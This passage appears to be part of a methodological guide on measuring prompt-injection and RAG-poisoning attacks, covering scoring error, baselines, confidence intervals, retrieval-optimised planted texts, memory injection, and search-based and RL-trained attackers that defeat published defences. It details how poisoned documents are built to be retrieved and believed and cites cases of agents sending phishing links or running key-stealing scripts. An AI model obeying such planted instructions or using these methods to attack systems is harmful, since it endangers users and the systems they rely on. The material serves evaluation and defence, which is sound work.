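Testers should therefore score a sample by hand and report how often the automatic scorer was wrong. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's own task, found that its automatic scores agreed with human annotators in 97.2% of judgements. That is good agreement, but it still matters when success is rare. Let t be the true success rate, m the share of successes that the scorer misses, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. The measured rate is then

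t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If m and f are both 2.8%, an attack that never works will have a measured ASR of 2.8%, and a measured ASR of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 7.6%. The 97.2% covers judgements about the user's task as well as the attack, so the real values of m and f could differ. A tester needs to estimate them separately.

Readers also need to check how a paper defines attack success rate (ASR). *AttackEval* (2026) uses the share of attack prompts that get past a filter, whatever the model does with them afterwards. By that definition, removing the filter gives an ASR of 100% even if the model ignores every attack.

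It also helps to score the user's task separately from the attacker's goal, as *Beyond Instruction Override* does. An agent may send a report to the right person and a copy to the attacker, in which case both the user and the attacker succeed. A defence may also stop an attack by refusing to answer, which leaves the user's task undone.

### The rate with no attack

Models sometimes do what the attacker wants without being attacked. In Liu and colleagues' code-review test, GPT-4.1's approval rate was 27% with no attack and 30% when the planted text simply asked for approval. The attack may have had no effect, but someone who saw only the second number might conclude that it works nearly a third of the time.

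If b is the rate with no attack and a is the rate with one, a better measure is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

This is the share of originally unfavourable verdicts that the attack made favourable, assuming it never did the reverse. The simple request scores 4% on this measure. Authority spoof, with a raw ASR of 86%, scores 81%.

Testers have to measure the baseline again for each defence, because a defence can change it. Llama-3.1-8B approved 13% of clean code changes with no defence, 29% with an added defensive instruction and 28% when the prompt repeated the user's request at the end. Meta-SecAlign-8B gave 15% of clean papers a rating of 8 or 9, compared with 3% for the undefended model.

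Another approach is to use only cases in which the model gives the unfavourable answer without an attack, but this can leave very few. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* warns that Llama-3.3-70B gave so few papers a low score before the attack that a handful of changed scores could produce extreme percentages.

### How many attempts

An attacker who can try again will succeed more often. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of the first k attempts works. If a paper reports an ASR without k, readers can infer little from it about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

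Testers can't calculate ASR@k from the success rate of single attempts. Suppose that rate is 5%. If every case has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed in 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of cases. But if the attack always works on 5% of cases and never on the rest, ASR@20 is still 5%. Testers have to run repeated attempts on each case to find out which is closer to the truth.

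The attacker's query budget can change the measured success rate considerably, even for strong models. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Gemini 4 Argon, attackers broke 13% of cases within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of up to 320. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, counts a case as broken if any attempt works and separately reports success on the first attempt. Readers need both numbers because many attackers don't get feedback. For example, an author who hides a line in a paper can't see the review and revise the line before the reviewer uploads the paper again.

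Repeated attempts also create more chances for scoring errors. If a scorer wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once in 150 attempts on 78% of cases. The same problem arises when a model sometimes gives the attacker's desired answer by chance. After finding a text that seems to work, a tester should run it several more times and check the responses by hand.

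### How many cases

With 50 cases, even a careful test gives only a rough estimate. The usual way to show this is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For success rates near 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With n cases, a measured rate p and z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

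| Successes | Cases | Measured ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 16 | 50 | 32% | 21–46% |
| 47 | 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 96–100% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 50% | 47–53% |

The second and third rows are Wang and colleagues' results for undefended Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, first with the fixed attack and then with their gradient-guided search. The intervals are far apart, so 50 cases are enough to show that the search is stronger than the fixed attack. An older search program succeeded on 40 of the same 50 cases, which gives an interval of 67–89%. This overlaps with the newer program's interval, so the comparison between the two programs is less clear.

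With 100 cases, as in each of Liu and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends at most about 10 percentage points either side. *BrowseSafe++* uses 1,024 cases per target, which reduces this to about 3 points. Running each of 50 cases ten times gives a better estimate for those 50, but it is not equivalent to testing 500 different cases, because the 50 may be unusual.

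When two tests use the same documents, it is better to compare them case by case than to check whether their confidence intervals overlap. Only the cases where the result changed help show whether the tests differ. GPT-4.1 approved 27 of 100 code changes with no attack and 30 with the simple request. These totals would be the strongest evidence of an effect if three verdicts changed to approval and none changed the other way. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is not good evidence that the request had any effect.

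Zero successes in 50 cases is good evidence that the attack rarely works on documents like those tested, but it doesn't show that the attack never works. An attack with a true success rate of 5% has an 8% chance of failing on all 50 cases, and one with a true rate of 2% has a 36% chance. A tester would need 381 cases without a success to bring the top of the Wilson interval below 1%.

A result for one attack can't be generalized to all attacks, however many cases are tested. Wang and colleagues' fixed attack failed on all 50 reports with Meta-SecAlign-8B, but their gradient-guided search succeeded on the same 50. The Wilson interval for the fixed attack was correct, but it applied only to that attack.

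Large benchmarks can have the same limitation. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but Chang and colleagues point out that they belong to four scenarios, all involving an email assistant. Chang and colleagues also found that 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties did not appear in any of the nine benchmarks they examined. Once a tester has enough cases to judge one attack, trying a different goal or a stronger attack will usually reveal more than adding another hundred documents.

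## Testing whether a poisoned document is retrieved and believed

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers put the planted text into the model's input themselves. Someone attacking a RAG system can only add a text to a collection that may hold millions of others. The text changes the answer only if the retriever selects it and the model then answers from it. Here, a model "believes" a planted text if it gives the output the attacker wanted. Testers can't tell from the final success rate whether the retriever or the model stopped a failed attack. This matters because an attacker can often get past the retriever for less than a dollar.

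### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, states the attacker's problem formally. The attacker has M target questions Q_1, …, Q_M and a wrong answer R_i for each. D is the original collection, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever returns for question Q_i. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise

(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Q_i; E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i]

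where 1[·] equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. This is the ASR over the target questions.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each planted text P rather than trying to solve this directly. The retrieval condition is that P is among the k texts returned for Q, so its embedding has to be close to the question's. The generation condition is that the model answers R when P is the only text in its context. An attacker needs the model to answer R when P is among other texts, but a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

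The two conditions can conflict. For example, a copy of the question is very similar to it but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build P from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means "joined to". I is the payload, a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. GPT-4 writes the passage, and if a model given it doesn't produce the wrong answer, the attacker asks for a new one. This took between one and three requests on average.

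S gets the text retrieved, and its construction depends on access to the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker can't even query the retriever, so S is simply the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and looks for the S that maximises

Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I))

where f_Q and f_T turn questions and texts into embeddings and Sim measures their similarity. The search starts from the question and replaces tokens with the help of gradients, which took about 26 seconds per text.

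The main experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. The collections contain 2,681,468 texts for Natural Questions, 5,233,329 for HotpotQA and 8,841,823 for MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five texts for each question. The table gives the percentage of planted texts that the retriever returned and the ASR with Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

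| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question + false passage (black-box) | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
| Optimised prefix + false passage (white-box) | 100 / 97 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 90 |
| False passage alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |

A planted document containing only the question is always retrieved but almost never changes the answer. A document containing only the false passage is persuasive, but on two of the three datasets the retriever misses more than half the copies. White-box access improved retrieval slightly without raising the attack success rate. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimised tokens sometimes disturb the passage's meaning, and that a copy of the question may itself help persuade the model.

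In two cells the ASR is well above the retrieval figure. This is possible because the ASR is a percentage of questions, while the retrieval figure is a percentage of planted texts. If the retriever returns two of the five planted texts for every question, the retrieval figure is 40%, but the model reads a planted text for every question, so the ASR can be as high as 100%. Testers who plant several texts should also report the share of questions for which at least one was retrieved.

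The size of the collection gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues planted the texts among 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the ASR was between 91% and 100%. But the models are from 2023 and earlier, so these ASRs are poor evidence of how often the same texts would mislead a current model.

### Five texts among five, or one among a hundred

If the retriever returns five texts and the attacker wrote all five, the model has no other source to answer from. An ASR of 97% is then weak evidence about how the model handles sources that disagree.

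Zou and colleagues tested that separately by fixing the number of planted texts among the five retrieved. On Natural Questions, their black-box texts succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. A single planted text succeeded 54% of the time on HotpotQA and 44% on MS-MARCO. Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones but didn't stop the attack. With five planted texts among 50 retrieved, the black-box version still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA and the white-box version 43%.

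*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can plant only one text per question. In the paper's attack, CorruptRAG, the planted text begins with the question, then states that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and that newer evidence supports the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions too.

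The next table shows their results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, one planted text and five retrieved texts. The last column is the ASR divided by the retrieval rate, assuming that the attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted text.

| Planted text | Retrieved | ASR | ASR when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens optimised only for retrieval | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 69% | 70% |
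| Prompt injection | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, original version | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The retriever returned both CorruptRAG's and PoisonedRAG's documents almost every time, so CorruptRAG's advantage comes entirely from how the model responds to them. The prompt injection was nearly as effective as CorruptRAG once the model received it, but the retriever failed to return it for one question in ten.

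In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions cases, depending on the model. This doesn't support their claim that attacks like PoisonedRAG are effective only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The single text may have had little competition, because when they checked the five texts normally retrieved for 50 questions, most questions had fewer than three that were relevant.

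The two papers also score answers differently. Zou and colleagues used substring matching and found it close to their own reading of the answers. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge, because substring matching can count a failed attack as a success, for example by finding the target answer "no" inside "I do not know". In their comparison with human readers, though, substring matching mostly underestimated the ASR. For black-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, the ASR was 58% by substring matching, 69% by the judge and 73% by human readers. A ten-point difference between ASRs from the two papers could therefore come from scoring alone.

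Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG's attack success rate stayed about the same as the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30. With ten texts retrieved, adding to the collection five texts that supported the correct answer lowered the rate from 97% to 80% for CorruptRAG and from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG. At least for CorruptRAG, the number of texts that contradict the planted one seems to matter more than the total number retrieved.

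None of these experiments tested one planted text among a hundred, and their results can't simply be extrapolated to that case. Retrieving 100 texts instead of 5 makes the planted text easier to retrieve, because it only has to be more similar to the question than the hundredth-best clean text instead of the fifth-best. Whether the model then believes it depends on the other 99 texts. For an obscure question, two of them might contain the correct answer and the rest be off topic, while for a question about OpenAI's chief executive, dozens might contradict the planted text.

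A tester whose system retrieves 100 texts should plant one, leave the other 99 as the retriever returns them, and record how many of those support the correct answer. Planting five texts for a system that retrieves five fairly represents an attacker who can supply all the evidence on a subject. That may be realistic for a product nobody else has written about, but it poorly represents one bad edit to an encyclopedia.

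### Why most injections never reach the model

A false passage about OpenAI's leadership resembles a question about OpenAI's leadership, so it has a fair chance of being retrieved even if the attacker doesn't optimise it. An instruction to send an email or ignore other sources is less likely to be retrieved this way because it usually doesn't resemble anything a user would ask.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted instruction would be retrieved, using 100 questions from each of 11 collections in BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. For each question, they planted one text, a general instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question. The planted text was never among the five texts retrieved, in any of the collections.

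The reason is easy to state for a retriever that ranks texts by similarity. Let s_k(Q) be the similarity between the question and the k-th most similar clean text. Ignoring ties, a single planted text P is retrieved only if

Sim(Q, P) > s_k(Q)

Adding a million irrelevant texts doesn't change s_k, but adding five very relevant ones can raise it a lot. Chang, Bao and colleagues then tried an optimised attack, and the results fit this pattern. The attack worked as well on collections of millions of texts as on one of 36,000, but it was less successful when many clean texts closely matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean text had an average similarity of 0.82 on questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

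The attack puts a short prefix before the instruction. The program draws 5,000 random ten-token prefixes, joins each to the instruction and uses the embedding model to measure the similarity of the combined text to the target question. It keeps the 20% with the highest similarity, makes the tokens in those prefixes more likely in the next draw, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The attacker must be able to send texts to the same embedding model the retriever uses, but doesn't need access to the retriever's weights or the collection. The 150,000 calls cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's cheaper models and $0.76 with Alibaba's, so a test on 100 questions would cost between $21 and $76.

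In the abstract of the USENIX Security 2026 version, Chang, Bao and colleagues claim near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but they tested the 11 benchmarks with one default embedding model and compared the eight models on a single benchmark of financial questions. Prefixes of 5 to 10 tokens gave near-perfect retrieval on seven benchmarks. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically gave rates above 80% and sometimes reached 90%. Repeating the question, as black-box PoisonedRAG does, achieved only about 20% on ArguAna.

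The attacker also has to guess the embedding model. A prefix built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, while prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. With OpenAI's model, a prefix optimised for the start of the text got it retrieved 80% of the time, but almost never when moved 20 tokens in. A title or header added before the text could therefore break the attack, which is another reason to plant the text in the original file and let the system process it as usual. Chang, Bao and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results with another model, although both are common and either might stop the attack.

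Many earlier tests of prompt injection assumed that the poisoned document would be retrieved. Some had the user ask about the "latest email" and made the attacker's email the latest. Others used a collection containing only one text. These tests are reasonable when the user opens the poisoned document directly, as a reviewer does with a submitted paper. For a system that searches a large collection, they measure only what happens after retrieval, and may greatly overstate the risk from an attacker who hasn't optimised for retrieval.

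The "never retrieved" result is limited because the planted text was only an instruction. An attacker who controls a useful page can add an instruction to it, and a system that retrieves whole pages will return the instruction with the useful material. If the system splits pages into passages, the passage with the instruction has to rank high enough on its own to be retrieved.

### When the two rates can be multiplied

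Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever returns the planted text, and b the share of those questions on which the model then gives the target output. If the target output never appears without the planted text, then

ASR = r × b

This is always true when b is measured on the questions for which retrieval succeeded. Testers often measure belief by pasting the planted text into the context for every question instead, which lets them test the model without building the retriever. Multiplying r by the resulting rate is valid only if the pasted text is identical to the retrieved text and has the same texts around it, and if the questions for which retrieval succeeds are as easy to corrupt as the others.

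Suppose a tester has 50 obscure questions and 50 well-documented ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Obscure | Well-documented | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Planted text retrieved | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Believed when pasted into every context | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Retrieved and believed | 36 | 3 | 39 |

Multiplying the overall retrieval and belief rates gives 60% × 50% = 30%, but the attack succeeds on 39% of questions. The model believed the text on 39 of the 60 questions where it was retrieved, or 65%, and 60% × 65% gives the correct 39%. The nine-point difference is the covariance between retrieval and belief, which measures how much the two tend to succeed on the same questions.

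The same pattern could easily appear in real tests. A well-documented question has many relevant clean texts, which make the planted text harder to retrieve, and some of them will contradict it. If the pattern does appear, multiplying the separately measured rates of retrieval and belief will make the system look safer than it is.

With several planted texts, a single retrieval rate is not enough. If a_j is the ASR when exactly j planted texts are among those retrieved, the overall rate is

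ASR = Σ P(j texts retrieved) × a_j

Zou and colleagues' black-box results on Natural Questions provide a rough check of the formula. The retriever returned 96% of the planted texts, or an average of 4.8 out of five per question. If it returned all five for 80% of questions and four for the other 20%, the formula gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%, compared with the 97% they measured.

An experiment by Chang, Bao and colleagues can be used to check whether the retrieval rate of a single text, multiplied by its success rate once retrieved, gives the overall success rate. They planted one email in an inbox from the Enron archive and had an agent answer ten common questions about the inbox. In one attack, the email told the agent to send messages containing a phishing link. When they assumed the email was retrieved, GPT-4o sent the link 77% of the time. When they put the user's question in front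 of the instruction and used a real retriever, the retriever returned the email 56% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 43%, and the measured success rate was 38%. For GPT-4o-mini, the product was 55% and the measured rate was 51%. With ten questions and five runs, these differences are well within the noise.

In another attack, multiplying the retrieval rate by the belief rate greatly underestimated the success rate. The planted email told a GPT-4o-mini agent to write to all the user's contacts. The instruction alone worked 47% of the time when the researchers assumed retrieval. With the optimised prefix and the user's question added, the retriever returned the email every time, so the predicted success rate was still 47%, but the agent sent the emails 84% of the time. The added text was meant to affect the retriever, but it seems to have affected the model too, perhaps by making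 the email look like an answer to the user's question. Testers should therefore measure belief with the complete planted text rather than the payload alone.

In the paper's tests, the attack's success also depended on the system around the model. When several agents shared the work, one planted email got GPT-4o to run a script that stole login keys in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in only 2% to 4% of trials, even though the retriever returned the email every time. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a script passed on by another agent and never saw the user's question or the planted email.

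Agents often rewrite the user's question before searching, so a poisoned text tuned to the user's original wording may not be retrieved. Testers should log the query the retriever received and the texts it returned. They can then calculate r and b from the same run instead of multiplying results from separate experiments.

### Long-term memory as a collection

Some agents store past exchanges in a long-term memory and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. For a tester, this memory is another searchable collection, but it grows with every conversation, and an attacker may be able to write to it just by talking to the agent.

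In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker edits the agent's stored records directly and optimises a trigger so that the retriever finds them. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) plants the records through ordinary queries, so the attacker doesn't need direct access. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, plant them in a single interaction. They also argue that AgentPoison's triggers don't carry over well to a real memory, because its contents keep changing and searches often use more than embeddings.

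The main test target was MemoryOS, a memory system with three layers. The most recent exchanges always go into the context. Older ones move to a middle layer, where the software groups them by topic and retrieves them using both embeddings and keywords. The last layer holds profiles of the user and the assistant. The attacker's message contains words typical of a topic such as health, so that the software files it under that topic. It also contains a string optimised to produce the target output from many positions and in many contexts. The attacker needs the weights of the agent's language model but no access to the memory.

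Tian and colleagues define the retrieval and attack success rates separately, as this kind of test requires. The retrieval success rate is the share of later questions on the topic for which the memory returns the planted exchange. The attack success rate is calculated only over those cases. On MemoryOS, the highest values they report are 35.4% for retrieval and 76.6% for attack success. The second figure can exceed the first only because it is conditional on retrieval. The two maxima may come from different settings, so their product, 27%, is an upper limit on the overall success rate in any one setting.

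The retrieval rate is far below the rates for RAG, but the attacker's task is harder. In *PoisonedRAG* and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the attacker knows the question in advance. Here the attacker knows only that it will be about health, which users can ask about in many ways. The keyword search may also make retrieval harder, and these results don't separate the two effects.

Testing memory takes a few extra steps. The tester should first check that the system stored the planted text and in what form, because some memory systems keep only a summary. In a system like MemoryOS, the tester then has to hold enough ordinary conversation to push the text out of the recent exchanges. Otherwise the text will be in the context automatically, and retrieval will appear to work every time. Repeating the measurement after more conversation shows how long the attack lasts. The tester should also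 find out whether users share a memory. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker has to plant the text through a document or tool that the victim's agent reads.

A low success rate per question can still mean a high risk for the user, because each question on the topic is another chance for the stored text to corrupt an answer. As with repeated attempts, this risk can't be calculated from the single-question rate alone, because the results for related questions aren't independent. If the memory fails to return the text for one question about back pain, it may well fail to return it for the next. Testers should therefore run whole series of related questions and count the users who receive at least one corrupted answer.

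## Tests that need only the model's outputs

A tester who rents a model through an API can't compute gradients, but can still send it planted texts and read its answers. The cheapest tests replay prewritten attacks. In the most expensive ones, other AI models write new attacks for each case and revise them hundreds of times. A model can resist nearly every prewritten attack and still fail most cases when attacks are revised this way, so an attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the tester also reports how hard the attacker tried.

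### Fixed attacks

Most well-known fixed attacks belong to five families. In the first, the attacker only states an instruction. In the second, the attacker adds a claim that earlier instructions are void. In the third, the attacker pretends that the model has already completed the user's task, so that the planted instruction looks like the next request. The fourth combines several of these tricks. In the fifth, the attacker claims authority, as in Liu and colleagues' authority spoof.

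Three public benchmarks supply most of the fixed attacks in published tests. One of them, Open-Prompt-Injection, has five attack formats. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) lists them as the plain instruction, the instruction preceded by special characters, a claim that earlier instructions are void, a fake completion of the original task, and all four combined.

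InjecAgent tests a single decision by an agent. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one of its cases, in which the user asks the agent to open a recipe page that contains a request to send $500 to a stranger's bank account. AgentDojo tests whole tasks, such as managing email or booking travel. Its attacks are harder to carry out because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in details correctly, such as the exact amount of a transfer.

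Fixed attacks need only one query for each attack text and test case. If a model obeys a plain instruction in a retrieved document, that is enough to show that it is unsafe. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found this in *PISmith* when they compared the benchmarks' fixed attacks with an attacker model they had trained. The table gives success rates in percent for a single attempt.

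| Model | InjecAgent, best fixed attack | InjecAgent, trained attacker | AgentDojo, best fixed attack | AgentDojo, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 99 | 23 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 | 100 | 20 | 64 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 95 | 2 | 24 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, resisted at least 97% of InjecAgent's fixed attacks. A newer model can't do much better, so the benchmark no longer separates robust models from weak ones. The attack texts have also been public for years, so a developer can train a model to recognise them without making it better at resisting other wordings.

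Tests with fixed attacks can even rank two defences in the wrong order. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell used two methods to train GPT-OSS-20B to behave the same with and without a planted instruction. One trained the model's outputs and the other its internal activations. Against the fixed attacks in Open-Prompt-Injection, output training had an ASR of 4.4%, compared with 29.6% for activation training. Against an attacker trained on each defended model, output training did worse, with 57.4% compared with 37.0%. The adaptive test used a different set of tasks, but output training had also done better against fixed attacks on those tasks.

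Some fixed attacks still work. Authority spoof got a favourable verdict from GPT-5.6 in 61% of long documents, even though the model's training data probably included many injected commands. A few new texts written for the application under test are therefore more useful than another run of a well-known benchmark.

### Searching for a text that works

An adaptive attack uses the system's responses to improve the planted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, tries them on the system, scores the results and uses the scores to revise the texts. The proposed texts can come from a simple program, a language model or a person.

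In an OpenAI experiment reported in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model got the same number of tries under two conditions: either the tries were independent, or the attacker saw the result of each try before writing the next. Revising attacks after seeing the results led to more successes, especially with many tries. The attacker wrote messages directly to the target model instead of planting text in a document, but the advantage should be similar for planted text.

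Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a widely used search method first developed for jailbreaks. It uses one language model as the attacker and another as the judge. In each round, the attacker writes several variants of each text still in the search. The judge discards variants that have drifted from the goal, the system under test responds to the rest, and the judge scores the responses. Only the highest-scoring texts go into the next round. A related method, PAIR, revises its text over a conversation instead of branching.

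A genetic search changes and recombines a population of texts and keeps the best. AutoDAN, another jailbreak method, does this and scores each text by the probability that the model gives to the target output. This score is much more informative than success or failure because it shows which failed texts came closer. But paid APIs often don't provide the probability of an output that the tester chooses. Nasr and colleagues treat access to probabilities as a separate level, between having the weights and seeing only the generated text. Without probabilities, a genetic search has to use some other score, such as a judge's rating.

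Jailbreak searches work only moderately well for prompt injection. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, Yin and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 11% for the jailbreak search TAP, compared with 4% for a plain instruction and 7% for a combined attack. On news summaries, the combined attack beat TAP by 37% to 21%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) suggests one reason. Jailbreak searches look for text that makes a model more willing to comply, but a more compliant model may still not make the tool call the attacker wants.

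A search for attacks designed for a specific defence can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

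Three of the 12 defences only change the prompt. One targets jailbreaks, and the other two, spotlighting and sandwiching, target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but a genetic search for attacks, in which a language model proposed the changes, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

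The same search raised the ASR against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%. It also got past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In the detector tests, after each try the search received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see.

An attacker may be able to beat a defence without knowing how it works, though knowing helps. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

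These numbers show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also warn against using the results to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks with different attacks.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

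TAP starts a new search for each test case, whereas a trained attacker learns from many cases and can then write an attack for a new one without searching. The attacker is a language model, often a small one. During training it writes planted texts, receives a reward of 1 when a text works and 0 when it doesn't, and becomes more likely to write texts like those that worked. It needs no weights or probabilities from the model under attack.

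RL-Hammer (2025) and PISmith both use a training method called GRPO. The attacker writes a group of texts for the same case, and the method compares each text with the rest of its group. If r_i is the reward of text i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the text's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

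This works badly against a strong defence. If every text in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. If 1% of the attacker's texts succeed and each group has 16 texts, about 85% of groups (0.99^16) contain no success. When a text does succeed, the attacker tends to copy it and eventually stop trying anything else.

RL-Hammer tries to solve this by training the attacker on both the defended model and an easier one without the defence, so that it can collect rewards from the start. But attacks that work on the easy model may not work on the defended one. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that one such attacker, trained against the paper's own defence, reached a success rate of 100% on the easy model during training but only 40% on the defended one. Testers should therefore look at the two rates separately, since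 the average could look high even if the attacker has barely learned to attack the defence.

Yin and colleagues changed the training instead. PISmith rewards variety when the attacker's texts become too similar, more strongly when successes are rare. It also gives rare successes up to several times the usual weight. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, ordinary GRPO reached an average success rate of 5%, while PISmith reached 87%. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the variety reward and to 57% without the extra weight.

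Their comparison covers 13 datasets, including several with long documents. The table shows their results in percent, averaged within three groups of datasets, again for Meta-SecAlign-8B and single attempts. "Strategy search" is the adaptive attack from PIArena.

| Attack | Question answering (4 datasets) | Retrieved passages (3) | Long context (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 3 | 3 | 6 |
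| Combined attack | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| TAP | 17 | 7 | 11 |
| PAIR | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Strategy search | 26 | 10 | 24 |
| RL-Hammer | 75 | 50 | 30 |
| PISmith | 93 | 92 | 80 |

Both trained attackers did worse on long contexts, but this was at least partly due to their training and may not mean that long contexts protect the model. Yin and colleagues had trained both on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset, none of them from the long-context group. When they trained PISmith on 300 examples that included retrieved passages and long documents, its average success rate over all 13 datasets rose from 87% to 99%.

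On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, RL-Hammer succeeded 59% of the time with retrieved passages and 1% of the time with the long version. The long version also tells the model to give only the answer, so length isn't the only difference. Still, a tester who trained an attacker on short passages and tested it on long ones could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system was safe. The training cases should resemble the documents, tasks and instructions in the real application.

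The same applies to agents. PISmith's attacker, trained on one part of AgentDojo, had a 24% success rate against GPT-5-nano on that benchmark. The rate rose to 52% after Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark to the training.

A tester can also stop training an attacker too soon. *AutoDojo* (2026) first compared RL-Hammer and PISmith with its own attack on an equal budget, then trained those two for as long as their developers had. Both improved against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved substantially, but AutoDojo's attack remained the strongest against eight defences. PISmith's full training took 44,800 tries (280 cases, 16 texts per case and ten passes through the data). A paper that reports that a trained attacker failed should state how many tries the training took.

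Even a well-trained attacker gives only a lower limit on the risk. In *Learning to Inject*, the trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where template-based attacks failed completely. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The tests may differ in other ways, but the first result alone would suggest a moderate weakness and give a tester no reason to expect the second.

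Training also rewards the attacker for exploiting mistakes in the scoring. If a rule wrongly counts a harmless response as a success, the attacker will probably find the error within thousands of tries and then learn to elicit more such responses. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules. In one example, an instruction banned symbols, and the automatic check counted an ordinary reply in Chinese as a violation. Reading a sample of successful attacks is therefore more important here than with fixed attacks.

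### Competitions between human attackers

Human attackers are slow and expensive, but they can notice things an automated search isn't looking for. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them. The participants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical expert would beat the search.

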